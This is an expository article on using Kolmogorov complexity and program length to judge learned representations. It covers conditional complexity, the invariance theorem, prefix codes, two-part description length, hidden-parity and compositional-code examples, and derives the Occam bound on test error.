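# Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of representation quality

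## Program length, representations and generalisation

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs the object and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, credit the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who arrived at it independently between 1960 and 1966. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen used it as the informal starting point for minimum description length, a practical method for choosing between statistical models.

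Some researchers in machine learning use the same idea to judge representations. A system that learns to recognise dogs in photographs usually first converts the pixel values into another form, typically a list of numbers, and a predictor works from that list. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, call the first stage an encoder and its output the features. Some encodings make the predictor's task much simpler than others do, and program length is one way to measure the difference. By this measure, a representation is good if a short program can compute the answer from it. Researchers who reason this way also expect predictors with short programs to do better on new cases, to learn from fewer examples and to stay accurate when conditions change. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

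### The shortest program for a string

Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x of zeros and ones. The definition presupposes a fixed programming language or, what comes to the same thing, a fixed universal machine U, which can run any program that any other computer can run. Then

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits.

The single line of code "for i from 1 to 10,000, print 1" outputs a string of 10,000 ones. For a string of ones of a different length, only the number in that line changes, and 10,000 takes only 14 binary digits to write. A string of n ones therefore has a complexity of roughly log₂ n bits plus a constant.

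One program that outputs a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses is the word "print" followed by the whole record, and there is almost certainly no much shorter one. This is because there are 2^10,000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^9,980 programs shorter than 9,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^20, about one in a million, has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

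A string can look random and still have low Kolmogorov complexity. The binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a fixed program can print the first n of them given n, so their complexity is again only about log₂ n. Real coin tosses have nearly the highest complexity a string can have. The statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that K is a useful measure of complexity at all because it is largest for pure noise (*Algorithmic Information Theory*, online notebook, 2015).

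For prediction, though, the length of the program needed to get from the input to the answer usually matters more than the complexity of the input. A grainy photograph may contain millions of bits of noise and still show a dog. Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), measures this: it is the number of bits in the shortest program that turns the input y into x. According to Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, this was the version that Kolmogorov actually defined. Suppose y is our record of 10,000 tosses and x is the same record with heads and tails swapped. K(x) is still about 10,000 bits, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to flip every bit of y. If x is instead an unrelated series of tosses, y doesn't help and K(x|y) stays near 10,000 bits.

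*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) measures the difficulty of a prediction problem by K(y|x), where x is the input and y is the right answer, for problems whose solutions differ in length and intricacy. K(y|x) does not capture difficulty when the answers are short. If the answer is either "dog" or "no dog", a very short program can print "dog" without reading the photograph, so K(y|x) is negligible however hard dogs are to recognise. A predictor has to be right for all inputs with a single program, so the relevant quantity is the complexity of the whole function, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every x. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) use K(f) in this sense in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* for the function that a neural network computes.

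### What the choice of language changes, and what nobody can compute

A program in LISP and a program in Java for the same string will usually differ in length, which seems to make K arbitrary. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Because LISP is a universal language, someone can write in it a translator that takes any Java program and carries it out. Put the translator in front of the shortest Java program for x, and the result is a LISP program for x. Hence

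K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c,

where c is the length of the translator. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so for any two universal languages the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages and not on the string.

The theorem does not give the size of the constant. Kolmogorov guessed, in a remark Bauwens and colleagues quote, that complexities measured in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. But a few hundred bits may exceed the entire complexity of a short object. Saying that a string has complexity 57 means little until we know the language, and critics of arguments from simplicity emphasise this.

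A second, more severe limit is that no program can compute K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Someone could add a loop that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. If the loop takes another 1,000 bits, plus about 30 to write down the number one million, the whole program is about 11,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that, by assumption, no program under a million bits can print. A longer program for K would only require a higher threshold. In Grünwald and Vitányi's general proof, the threshold m would have to satisfy m ≤ 2 log₂ m + c for some fixed c, which is false once m is large enough.

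Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find, because the length of any program that outputs x is one. For example, the length of a compressed file plus the length of its decompressor is an upper bound on the original file's complexity. The length of an object under an actual code of this kind is called its description length.

The sources differ in tone on how close such bounds come to K. Grünwald and Vitányi regard a compressor such as gzip as a workable approximation for most strings of interest, while Shalizi warns flatly in his notebook that gzip does not approximate K. These positions are compatible, because "most strings of interest" leaves room for bad failures. For example, gzip cannot compress the binary digits of π, so its bound is too high by almost the full length of the file. No general method can detect such failures because, as Bauwens and colleagues note, any computable lower bound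 on complexity stays below some fixed ceiling, no matter how long the strings become.

The same asymmetry applies to representations. A researcher can show that a short program suffices after a given representation by writing one, but generally cannot show that a rival representation has no equally short program. In practice, researchers therefore compare representations using upper bounds on program length.

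### Codes, and descriptions in two parts

Programs have to be readable by a machine that does not know in advance where they end, and this puts a price on short programs. A prefix-free code is one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a small example with codewords for the numbers 1 to 4:

| Number | Codeword | Length | 2 to the minus length |
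|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

The message 1421 becomes 0111100. A receiver reading from the left finds 0, 111, 10 and 0, and can tell where each codeword ends without looking ahead. If we had chosen the shorter codewords 0, 1, 00 and 01, then 00 could mean either 3 or two 1s.

The last column adds up to exactly 1. For every prefix-free code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, the Kraft inequality holds:

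Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives a three-line proof that the codeword lengths l of a prefix-free code satisfy the inequality Σ 2^(−l) ≤ 1. Of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, half begin with 0, a quarter begin with 10, and a share 2^(−l) begin with any given codeword of length l. No sequence can begin with two different codewords, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, which a prefix-free code does not allow. The shares therefore do not overlap, so their sum is at most 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths.

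Giving one object a short codeword therefore means giving others longer ones. Probability is limited in the same way, because making one outcome more likely leaves less probability for the rest. Under the best code for a distribution, an outcome of probability P gets a codeword of about −log₂ P bits, which is one bit for probability 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Conversely, the numbers 2^(−length) behave like probabilities. From here on, K is defined using programs that form a prefix-free set, so that the values 2^(−K(x)) also sum to at most 1. A string of 10,000 coin tosses needs only 27 extra bits to encode its length. The prefix-free requirement makes it possible to divide a fixed chance of error among infinitely many programs. The Occam bound, a theorem about error on new data, depends on this.

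Codes of this kind also let us weigh a model against its mistakes. Shaw and colleagues explain two-part description length with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the same inputs X. Only Alice has the labels Y. She first sends Bob a model h and then sends the labels in a code based on the model's predictions. The total is

L(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h),

that is, the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model.

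If Alice has 1,000 photographs, half of them of dogs, sending a dog-or-not label for each one separately takes 1,000 bits. She could first send a 100-bit rule that gives 95% probability to the correct label for 950 of the photographs and 5% for the other 50. The labels then take 286 bits, and the whole message takes 386. A better, 250-bit rule gives 99% to the correct label for 990 photographs and 1% for the other ten. This reduces the labels to 81 bits and the message to 331, because the rule shortens the labels by more than its own extra length. A 400-bit rule that predicted every label with certainty would raise the total to 400, so by this measure Alice should treat the last ten labels as noise. A table that lists every label is the worst rule, since the model itself then takes the full 1,000 bits.

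Rissanen's principle is to choose the model with the smallest total message length. The first part of the message then holds the regularities in the data and the second part holds the accidental details. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example of astronomical observations, the first part would contain the law of gravity and the second the measurement errors. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) add in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that for a large enough dataset, the best first part is a description of the process that generated the data. Shaw and colleagues prove that if the model's description length is its Kolmogorov complexity, no other two-part code can be shorter by more than a constant on any dataset. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so in practice statisticians use computable codes for their models.

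### Learning from examples

The other half of the vocabulary comes from statistical learning theory. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces it with the example of a shopper who has tasted some mangoes and wants a rule that predicts, from colour and softness alone, whether the next one will be good. The rule's training error is the share of the tasted mangoes it gets wrong. Its expected error is the probability that it gets a new mango wrong. The shopper can calculate the training error but cares about the expected error, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap.

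All of this assumes that every mango, tasted or not, comes independently from the same source. No mango influences which one comes next, and the market does not change its supplier. Without a single source, it would be unclear which new mangoes the expected error refers to.

Suppose half the mangoes are good, and a rule stores the result for each mango already tasted and declares all others bad. Its training error is zero and its expected error is one half, so its generalisation gap is one half. Its program grows with every mango tasted, whereas a rule such as "good if the softness is between 0.4 and 0.6" stays the same length. Jonathan Baxter similarly argued in the doctoral thesis *Learning Internal Representations*, which went online in 2019, that a representation that learns its data by rote will generally be far more complex than one that exploits regularities.

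However, a small gap does not guarantee a good predictor, so a short program is useful only if it also fits the examples. The program "call every mango bad" is extremely short and its gap will be close to zero on any large sample, but it is wrong half the time.

Colour and softness are a representation. The raw input x might be a photograph of the mango and a pressure sensor reading. The representation φ turns this input into two numbers, φ(x), and the shopper's rule is the downstream program g that maps these numbers to an answer. The full mapping from raw input to answer is the target function, f(x) = g(φ(x)). A rule that started from the photograph would have to find the mango before it could use its colour.

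In discussions of this argument, "computation model" means the downstream program g, the predictor that comes after the representation. Theorists of computation use the similar phrase "model of computation" for a type of machine, such as a Turing machine. Sterkenburg and colleagues use "representation" for the choice of which class of predictors to consider, not for how to encode the input.

### The argument in four links

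With these terms the case for judging representations by program length takes the form of a chain.

1. **The representation shortens the downstream program.** After a well-chosen φ, the shortest program that gets from φ(x) to the answer is shorter than the shortest program that gets there from x.

2. **A short downstream program has a small generalisation gap.** If a short program does well on the training examples, it should do about as well on new examples from the same source. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) relies on this step in a setting where a sender encodes inputs as messages and a receiver reconstructs them: the lower the complexity of the encoding, the more easily the receiver's accuracy should carry over from training set to test set. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) applies the step to trained networks, where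 a smaller compressed size gives a tighter limit on the error. Compressing the raw weights works poorly, because they still contain random information from the start of training.

3. **A predictor with a small gap needs fewer examples.** The number of examples that a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence is its sample complexity. If short programs have small gaps even on modest samples, a learner that looks for short programs can stop collecting data sooner. Elmoznino and colleagues state the expectation directly: the simpler the model, the sooner it generalises from limited data.

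4. **The predictor is therefore more robust.** It should keep working when the data change, for instance when the market switches to a different variety of mango. Here the chain leaves the assumption of a single source behind. The generalisation gap compares a training sample with new data from the same source, so a small gap does not by itself imply anything about the new variety.

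## How a representation shortens the program that follows it

According to the first link of the chain, a well-chosen representation φ makes the downstream program g shorter. Simple bookkeeping limits how much shorter. Take the shortest program for φ and the shortest program for g, and put a fixed instruction in front of them: run the first on the input x, then run the second on the result. Together they form a program for the target function f(x) = g(φ(x)). The shortest program for f cannot be longer than this one, so

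K(f) ≤ K(φ) + K(g) + c,

where c is the length of the instruction, which is the same for every φ and g. The two programs need no separator because they come from a prefix-free set, as *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) notes for pairs of strings. *Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) gives the general rule: if a fixed computation turns several strings into one, the complexity of the result is at most the sum of their complexities plus a constant.

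Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound on the downstream program:

K(g) ≥ K(f) − K(φ) − c.

A representation can therefore shorten the program that follows it by at most about its own length. If f needs a million bits and the representation φ needs a thousand, the program g that follows still needs at least about 999,000.

A long φ, on the other hand, guarantees nothing. A million bits of detail about dog breeds will not help a program that reads number plates. For two strings, *Algorithmic Statistics* gives an exact version of the bookkeeping:

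K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*), up to a constant,

where x* is a shortest program for x. The pair costs as much as x plus whatever y adds to it. In the same way, g can be no shorter than the shortest program for f that may use φ free of charge, give or take a constant. Only the part of φ that bears on f can produce a saving.

All this assumes that some program g can compute the correct answer from φ's output. No such g exists if φ gives the same output for two inputs with different answers. For example, a representation that outputs 0 for every input has a very short program, but it is useless because it discards all information about the input.

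### The parity of a hidden subset

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) discusses a task in which it is easy to see what the program's bits are used for. The input is a string of zeros and ones. Someone has secretly marked some of the positions, and the answer is 1 if the marked positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, if the input is 101101 and the marked positions are the second, third and sixth, they hold 0, 1 and 1, which is two ones, so the answer is 0.

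Suppose the input has 100 bits, a coin toss decides whether to mark each position, and g counts the ones at the marked positions. Each of the 2^100 possible subsets gives a different function, because if two subsets differ at some position, their functions give different answers on the input with a single one at that position. Fewer than 2^80 programs are shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one subset in a million has a program that short. A few subsets, such as "every third position", have short programs, but coin tosses almost never produce them. A program that contains the 100 marks and a fixed loop for counting ones can always compute g. Therefore, g needs about 100 bits on the raw input.

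Suppose φ turns the input into 16 features, one of which is the parity. The downstream program only has to return that feature, say the eleventh. Picking one of 16 takes 4 bits, plus a constant for the instruction to return it. The other bits are now in φ, which by the lower bound must contain at least about 96 of the original 100. If φ simply stores the marks, it contains all 100.

The bits can also be split exactly between φ and g. Suppose φ stores the first 96 marks and computes 16 parities, one for each way of filling in the last four. Then φ contains 96 bits, and g supplies the other 4 by picking one of the 16 parities.

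Program length has to be weighed against accuracy, which Whitney and colleagues also illustrate with parity. They compare the raw bits with a single feature that matches the parity except in a random share α of cases. A program that returns this feature has constant length but is wrong with probability α, and no program that sees only the feature can do better. The raw bits need a program of 100 bits, which is never wrong. The better representation depends on how much error the user will tolerate, so Whitney and colleagues ask the user to set a tolerance first. The two representations also differ in how many labelled examples a learner needs, which is a separate calculation.

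### When the representation contains the answer

In the extreme case, φ is the target function itself. The downstream program then only copies its input, so K(g) is a small constant for any task. In *DirectProbe*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) judge a representation by the performance and complexity of the best classifier that can follow it. They accept that the best representation by this standard is trivially one identical to the label, but object that such a representation is "over-specialized to one task".

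K(g) by itself therefore cannot rank representations. One remedy is to fix φ before anyone tosses the coins that choose the task, so that φ can contain the hidden marks only by luck. With φ fixed, different target functions need different downstream programs, and fewer than 2^80 programs are shorter than 80 bits. So any fixed representation, however large, brings fewer than one in a million of the possible parity tasks below 80 bits. A good representation shortens the programs for only a small selection of tasks, and its designer has to hope that the tasks that come up are among them. People who reuse a pretrained model are in this position, since φ already exists and its length no longer counts against the new task.

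The other remedy is to judge φ over many tasks, counting its length once and adding the length of each downstream program. Suppose there are 16 hidden subsets and φ computes the parity of each. Storing the marks takes 1,600 bits. If the tasks are just these 16 parities, each downstream program needs 4 bits to select one, so the total with φ is 1,600 + 16 × 4 = 1,664 bits. Sixteen separate programs on the raw input would need only 1,600 bits, so φ saves nothing.

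But suppose each task is to say whether two of the 16 parities differ, with one task for each of the 120 pairs. On the raw input, each task is again the parity of a hidden subset, which contains the positions marked for exactly one of the two parities, so its program takes about 100 bits. Separate programs for all 120 tasks take about 12,000 bits. With φ, each program only has to name a pair, which takes about 7 bits, so the total falls to 1,600 bits for φ plus 840 for the programs, or 2,440. The representation now reduces the total length because the tasks share the same 16 parities.

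In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) work out what a representation must preserve for a stated family of future tasks. They treat two inputs as equivalent if every task in the family gives them the same answer. A representation suffices for the family if it never gives the same code to two inputs that are not equivalent. For example, a red ball and a red box can share a code if the only task is to say whether an object is red, but they need different codes once the family also includes saying whether it is round. Adding tasks can only make the required distinctions finer.

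Their experiments show that two networks can score almost the same on one task but differ much more on others. The researchers trained nine pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They trained one network in each pair to also preserve distinctions that later tasks would need. The two networks in a pair differed on average by only 0.0036 on the task they were trained for, but on new tasks with few labelled examples, the networks trained to preserve those distinctions scored 0.1718 higher. On held-out tasks of the kind the researchers had anticipated, the advantage was similar with few labels, but with full supervision it shrank to 0.0241, which is not clearly different from zero.

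Meng and colleagues also found that keeping the distinctions is not enough. When they recoded the features in a different reversible way for each sample, the reuse score fell from 0.4096 to 0.0154. Undoing the recoding restored it. A single downstream program can undo a recoding that all samples share, but not one that changes from sample to sample with no sign of which applies. These scores support judging φ by a family of tasks, but they measure accuracy, so they do not show that program length is the right way to judge it.

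*Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), a survey, suggests averaging performance over diverse tasks instead of relying on one benchmark. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) argues that even scores on a range of tasks do not directly show how a representation is organised.

### Short transformations that help a great deal

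Some very useful representations hardly change K(g). Suppose points are spread evenly over a disc, and the task is to tell the inner half of the area, a disc of radius 1, from the ring around it. In Cartesian coordinates the rule is x² + y² < 1. In polar coordinates, which give each point's distance r from the centre and its angle, the rule is r < 1. In a code with 4 bits per symbol, "x\*x+y\*y<1" takes 36 bits and "r<1" takes 12. The change of coordinates saves 24 bits, whether there are a hundred points or a billion.

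Changing from Cartesian to polar coordinates matters far more for a linear classifier, which can only separate the classes with a straight line. The best line in Cartesian coordinates classifies about 61% of the points correctly, while the line r = 1 in polar coordinates classifies all of them correctly.

*Quantifying the effect of representations on task complexity* (Zilly, Hetzel and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. If y is x² plus some noise, and x lies between 0 and 1, linear regression fits y much better from x² than from x, although x and x² determine each other. The paper considers only reversible representations, which all carry the same information about the answer.

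When φ is reversible, g can first undo φ and then compute f, so K(g) is at most K(f) plus the length of a program that undoes φ. If running time does not matter, that program is hardly longer than φ, because it can try every possible input until φ gives the right output. K(g) and K(f) therefore differ by at most about K(φ). A similar result in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) is that applying a fixed computable transformation to strings raises their complexity by at most a constant.

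Encrypting every input with the same 256-bit key increases K(g) by at most the length of the key and a decryption routine, which is very little compared with the length of a program that recognises dogs. But Zilly and colleagues are surely right that an encrypted dataset is unlikely to be useful to a learner. Program length on a universal machine doesn't capture most of what makes polar coordinates helpful and encryption harmful, because those effects depend on which functions a learner can express and how long it can search.

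Zilly and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring length in the model's own code. In their account, each type of model comes with an assumed distribution for the data, and a representation is better when the data fit that distribution more closely and so take fewer bits to encode. They trained more than 8,000 networks on three image datasets and report that a score based on simple linear regressions predicted which representations would lead to better results. They conclude that a representation may have to suit both the task and the model. Measuring length this way gives up the main attraction of Kolmogorov complexity, which is that the choice of language changes it only by a constant.

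### Codes built from parts

The savings are larger when a representation consists of parts that the downstream program can use separately. Suppose there are 100 objects, one for each combination of ten colours and ten shapes, and φ gives each object a two-digit code from 00 to 99. Both of the following codes give every object its own number:

- The first digit stands for the colour and the second for the shape.
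- Someone has drawn the 100 numbers from a hat and handed them out to the objects.

A downstream program that names the object behind each number must contain the mapping. There are 100! ways to pair 100 numbers with 100 objects, so specifying an arbitrary pairing takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. If the code has one digit for colour and one for shape, there are only 10! ways to assign digits to colours, 10! ways to assign digits to shapes, and two ways to order the digits. Specifying such a mapping takes log₂(2 × 10! × 10!), or about 45 bits.

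The counts come from *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Lavoie et al., 2023). For m attributes with v values each, there are (v^m)! one-to-one mappings, and m!(v!)^m of them are compositional, meaning that each part of the code always stands for the same attribute and each symbol in it for the same value. The gap widens quickly as attributes are added. With a third attribute of ten values, there are 1,000 objects, and an arbitrary mapping takes about 8,530 bits while a compositional one takes about 68.

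A program that decides whether an object is red is also shorter with the compositional code. It has to specify which digit to check and which value means red, which takes about 4 bits. With the numbers from the hat, it needs a list of the ten red objects. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten numbers out of 100, so the list takes 44 bits.

Measures of information cannot detect the difference between the two codes, because both identify every object perfectly and so carry the same information about colour and shape. Ren, Lavoie and colleagues conclude that mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is not enough to single out the compositional codes. Whitney and colleagues raise a related objection, that the raw data always score at least as high on mutual information as any representation of them, because processing cannot add information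 about the answer. Program length does distinguish the two codes. It can also show that a representation makes matters worse. For example, a φ that scrambles the numbers is up to 525 bits longer, and g then needs the same number of extra bits to unscramble them.

The shortest mappings give every object the same code. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* attributes such codes to too much pressure to compress, and arbitrary codes to too much emphasis on telling meanings apart.

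Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, examined all these cases on a small scale. Four objects (a blue circle, a blue box, a red circle and a red box) and four two-bit codes allow 256 mappings. Eight are compositional, 16 are one-to-one but arbitrary, four give every object the same code, and the rest give some objects, but not all four, the same code. Ren trained the same network from the same starting point on each mapping. It learned the compositional mappings faster than the arbitrary ones, and it learned the four single-code mappings fastest.

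Across the 256 mappings, networks generally learned a mapping faster when its description was shorter, with correlations of about 0.44 to 0.69 for simple fully connected networks. However, the correlation was negative for a convolutional network trained on images with the Adam optimiser. Trained networks may therefore tend towards short codes, but this depends on the network and how it is trained.

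### A simple representation or a simple predictor

A representation can make g short without being simple itself. The table illustrates this with the hidden parity example, comparing three representations of 1,000 random inputs of 100 bits each. The lengths are approximate, in bits, and leave out constants and logarithmic terms.

| Representation | Program for φ | Description of its 1,000 outputs | Downstream program |
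|---|---|---|---|
| The raw bits | 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| The parity alone | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The same output for every input | 0 | 0 | None exists |

The raw bits have the shortest possible φ and the longest outputs. The parity has the shortest g, although its φ is the longest of the three. A constant output is the simplest by both of the first two columns, but it makes the task impossible.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, study the simplicity of the outputs themselves. Let Z be the list of vectors that a representation produces for a sample of inputs. They assume that the shortest program for Z first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each vector, then converts the sentences into vectors by a fixed rule, and finally corrects the remaining errors. With W for the sentences, their measure of compositionality is

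C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W).

The numerator, K(Z), is large if the representation can express many different things. The denominator is small if the rule that turns sentences into vectors is short and accurate. For three-word sentences over ten words, a rule that looks up whole sentences in a table needs 1,000 entries, while a rule that looks up each word and strings the results together needs ten. A constant representation has a small K(Z) but scores badly on this measure because it can express only one thing.

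Elmoznino and colleagues tested C(Z) on artificial representations whose generating programs they knew, so they did not have to estimate the complexities. C(Z) rose with sentence length and fell when the vectors depended on groups of words instead of single words, as the meaning of an idiom does. A common alternative measure, the correlation between distances among sentences and distances among vectors, fell as sentences grew longer and was highest for a vocabulary of a single word, which can express nothing. In these tests, C(Z) matched intuitions about compositionality better than the correlation did.

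A high C(Z) does not generally make the downstream program short. The raw bits in the parity task are about as compositional as a representation can be, since every bit is an independent part and the rule for combining them is to write them in a row. But g still needs 100 bits. Parts help when the task depends on a few of them in a simple way, as the question about red objects does. No property of the representation alone can guarantee a short program, because the task does not appear in the formula.

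### Structure and noise in the labels

One could also try to measure the difficulty that remains after φ by the complexity of the labels given the inputs, taken over a whole dataset. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, show that this quantity mixes two things that have to be kept apart. They define the complexity of a dataset D of N examples as

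C(D) = min over p of [ −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + K(p) ],

where p is a predictor that assigns probabilities to the labels. This is a two-part description length with Kolmogorov complexity as the code for the model. If the examples come independently from one source, and a program can compute the source's label probabilities, then for large N the minimum is very probably

C(D) = N · H(y | x) + K(p),

where p is now the true rule for the labels. H(y | x) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty about a label that remain for someone who has seen the input and has the rule.

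If each label in 10,000 examples of the hidden parity is flipped with a probability of 10%, the noise contributes 0.469 bits per label, or 4,690 bits in all, and the rule contributes about 100. Doubling the number of examples doubles the noise term to 9,380 bits and leaves the rule at about 100. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the total for 10,000 examples is 10,000 bits, more than twice as much as for the noisy parity, although there is nothing to learn. Achille and colleagues describe random labels as a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task. Only K(p), the length of the predictor, reflects what there is to learn.

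More than one predictor p can reach the minimum total. For random labels, a predictor that memorises all 10,000 gives about the same total as one that assigns both labels equal probability. Achille and colleagues choose the shortest predictor that reaches the minimum, which here is the equal-probability one.

They also trace how the number of bits needed to encode the labels falls as longer predictors become available. For the noisy parity, a predictor much shorter than 100 bits can do little better than memorise a few labels, so each bit added to it saves about one bit on the labels. At around 100 bits, the marks fit into the program and the number of bits needed for the labels drops by half. After that only the noise is left, and each extra bit again saves about one bit. In tasks with more varied structure, short predictors can already handle the easy cases. Their example is a program that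 tells aeroplanes from fireplaces by counting blue pixels, which fails on a fireplace painted blue.

The predictor in this definition receives one input at a time. A program that received all the inputs at once could exploit accidents of the dataset. If 10,000 examples are sorted so that the 5,000 negative ones come first, two numbers, which take about 25 bits, are enough to reproduce every label, however hard the task is. Shuffling the data does not fully solve the problem, because the program could also extract information about the rule from the other inputs. Achille and colleagues prove that C(D) can be arbitrarily large even when the complexity of all the labels given all the inputs stays below a fixed constant for every ordering of the data.

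The complexity of outputs given inputs is the right choice for other purposes. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) ask how short a completely faithful description of an AI system's behaviour can be. They prove that the length of such a description plus the system's average prediction loss is at least the expected value of K(Y | X), apart from small terms, where X is an input and Y is an output such as a chatbot's answer. They chose this quantity after proving that the complexity of the environment's probability rule does not give the limit they were looking for. Their question is about accounting for the outputs in full, including what no rule predicts. A representation can help only with the part that follows a rule, so the length of the predictor is the relevant quantity for comparing representations.

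Conditional complexity can also be used to compare two learned objects. In 1996 the psychologists Chater and Hahn used it in *Representational Distortion as a Theory of Similarity* to explain how people judge similarity. They proposed that two mental representations are similar if a short program turns one into the other. For example, 1 2 3 4 5 is similar to 2 3 4 5 6 because "add 1 to each digit" turns the first into the second, but no such instruction turns 8 5 7 4 9 into 8 7 9 0 5. The measure can change when the two objects are swapped, as can people's judgements of similarity.

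Achille and colleagues similarly define the distance from one learning task to another as the length of the shortest program that turns a good predictor for the first into a good predictor for the second. The distance from a predictor that computes all 16 hidden parities to one that computes only the eleventh is about 4 bits. The reverse distance is about 1,500 bits, because the program has to include the missing marks for the other 15 parities.

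## From short programs to bounds on test error

The second link of the chain is that a short program that does well on the training examples should do about as well on new examples from the same source. A theorem called the Occam bound makes this precise. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source and that someone fixed the code for programs before seeing the examples. The bound holds however the learner found the program.

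### Deriving the Occam bound

Start with a single predictor that somebody wrote down before collecting any data. It is either right or wrong on each of n examples, so its training error is an average of n independent results, and such averages rarely stray far from their expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the training error comes out more than ε below the expected error is at most e^(−2nε²). Set this equal to a failure probability δ′ that we are willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ′,

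expected error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 examples and δ′ = 0.05, the added term is 0.012.

The inequality does not cover a predictor chosen because it did well on the sample. Suppose a shopper tries a million rules on 20 mangoes, and each rule guesses by tossing a coin. Any given rule has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right, but the chance that at least one does is about 61%. If one does, the shopper will pick it for its zero training error and then be wrong about half the time on new mangoes.

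The solution is to distribute the total failure probability δ unevenly among the predictors, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes. A predictor whose codeword has L bits gets the share δ · 2^(−L). Replacing δ′ with this share turns ln(1/δ′) into L ln 2 + ln(1/δ), so each extra bit of length adds about 0.69.

The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Statisticians call this the union bound. Here the sum is δ times Σ 2^(−L) over all programs, and by the Kraft inequality Σ 2^(−L) is at most 1 for any prefix-free code. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every program in the code satisfies

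expected error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound holds for all programs at once, so the learner can search in any way and pick any program after seeing the sample. The table gives some values for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Program length L | Added term | Bound on expected error if the training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.07 |
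| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 20,000 bits | 0.83 | More than 1 |

The last column comes from a version of the theorem for predictors that make no mistakes on the sample, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) derives in the same way. A predictor with an expected error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−nε). The same budget then gives a bound of (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is much tighter for short programs because it has no square root. The shortest program that fits the whole sample cannot be longer than the shortest program for the target function. A learner who finds it therefore gets a bound that depends on the target function's complexity, without having to know that complexity.

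A rule that stores the label of every example needs about one bit per example, or 10,000 bits here. Its added term is 0.59, and more data will not reduce it because L grows as fast as n. Tossing a coin to answer a yes-or-no question has an expected error of 0.5, so a bound this high is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than a trivial guarantee.

The proof doesn't depend on L measuring simplicity. It works for any weights that sum to at most 1 and are chosen without looking at the sample. *The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes that the bound is tighter when the weights happen to favour predictors with low training error, and looser but still valid otherwise. Theorists therefore dispute whether the bound gives any reason to prefer simplicity as such.

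In a universal language, the smallest possible L is the Kolmogorov complexity of the predictor. Any longer program for the same predictor also gives a valid bound on test error, so a computable upper bound on the complexity is enough.

The choice of language matters for small samples. If a program takes 100 bits in one language and 400 in another, then with 10,000 examples the added term is 0.06 for the first language and 0.12 for the second. With a million examples the terms are 0.006 and 0.012, so the difference hardly matters.

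### When the representation counts towards the length

A predictor that works on a representation consists of two programs, φ and g. If φ was fixed without using the sample, L is only the length of g given φ. If the learner built φ from the same sample, L must also include the length of φ.

The proof of the bound needs a fixed list of candidate predictors. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) states this condition in a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research and test their models on a validation set. The set of possible descriptions and the decoder that turns each description into a predictor must both be fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. A representation that already exists by then can be part of the decoder.

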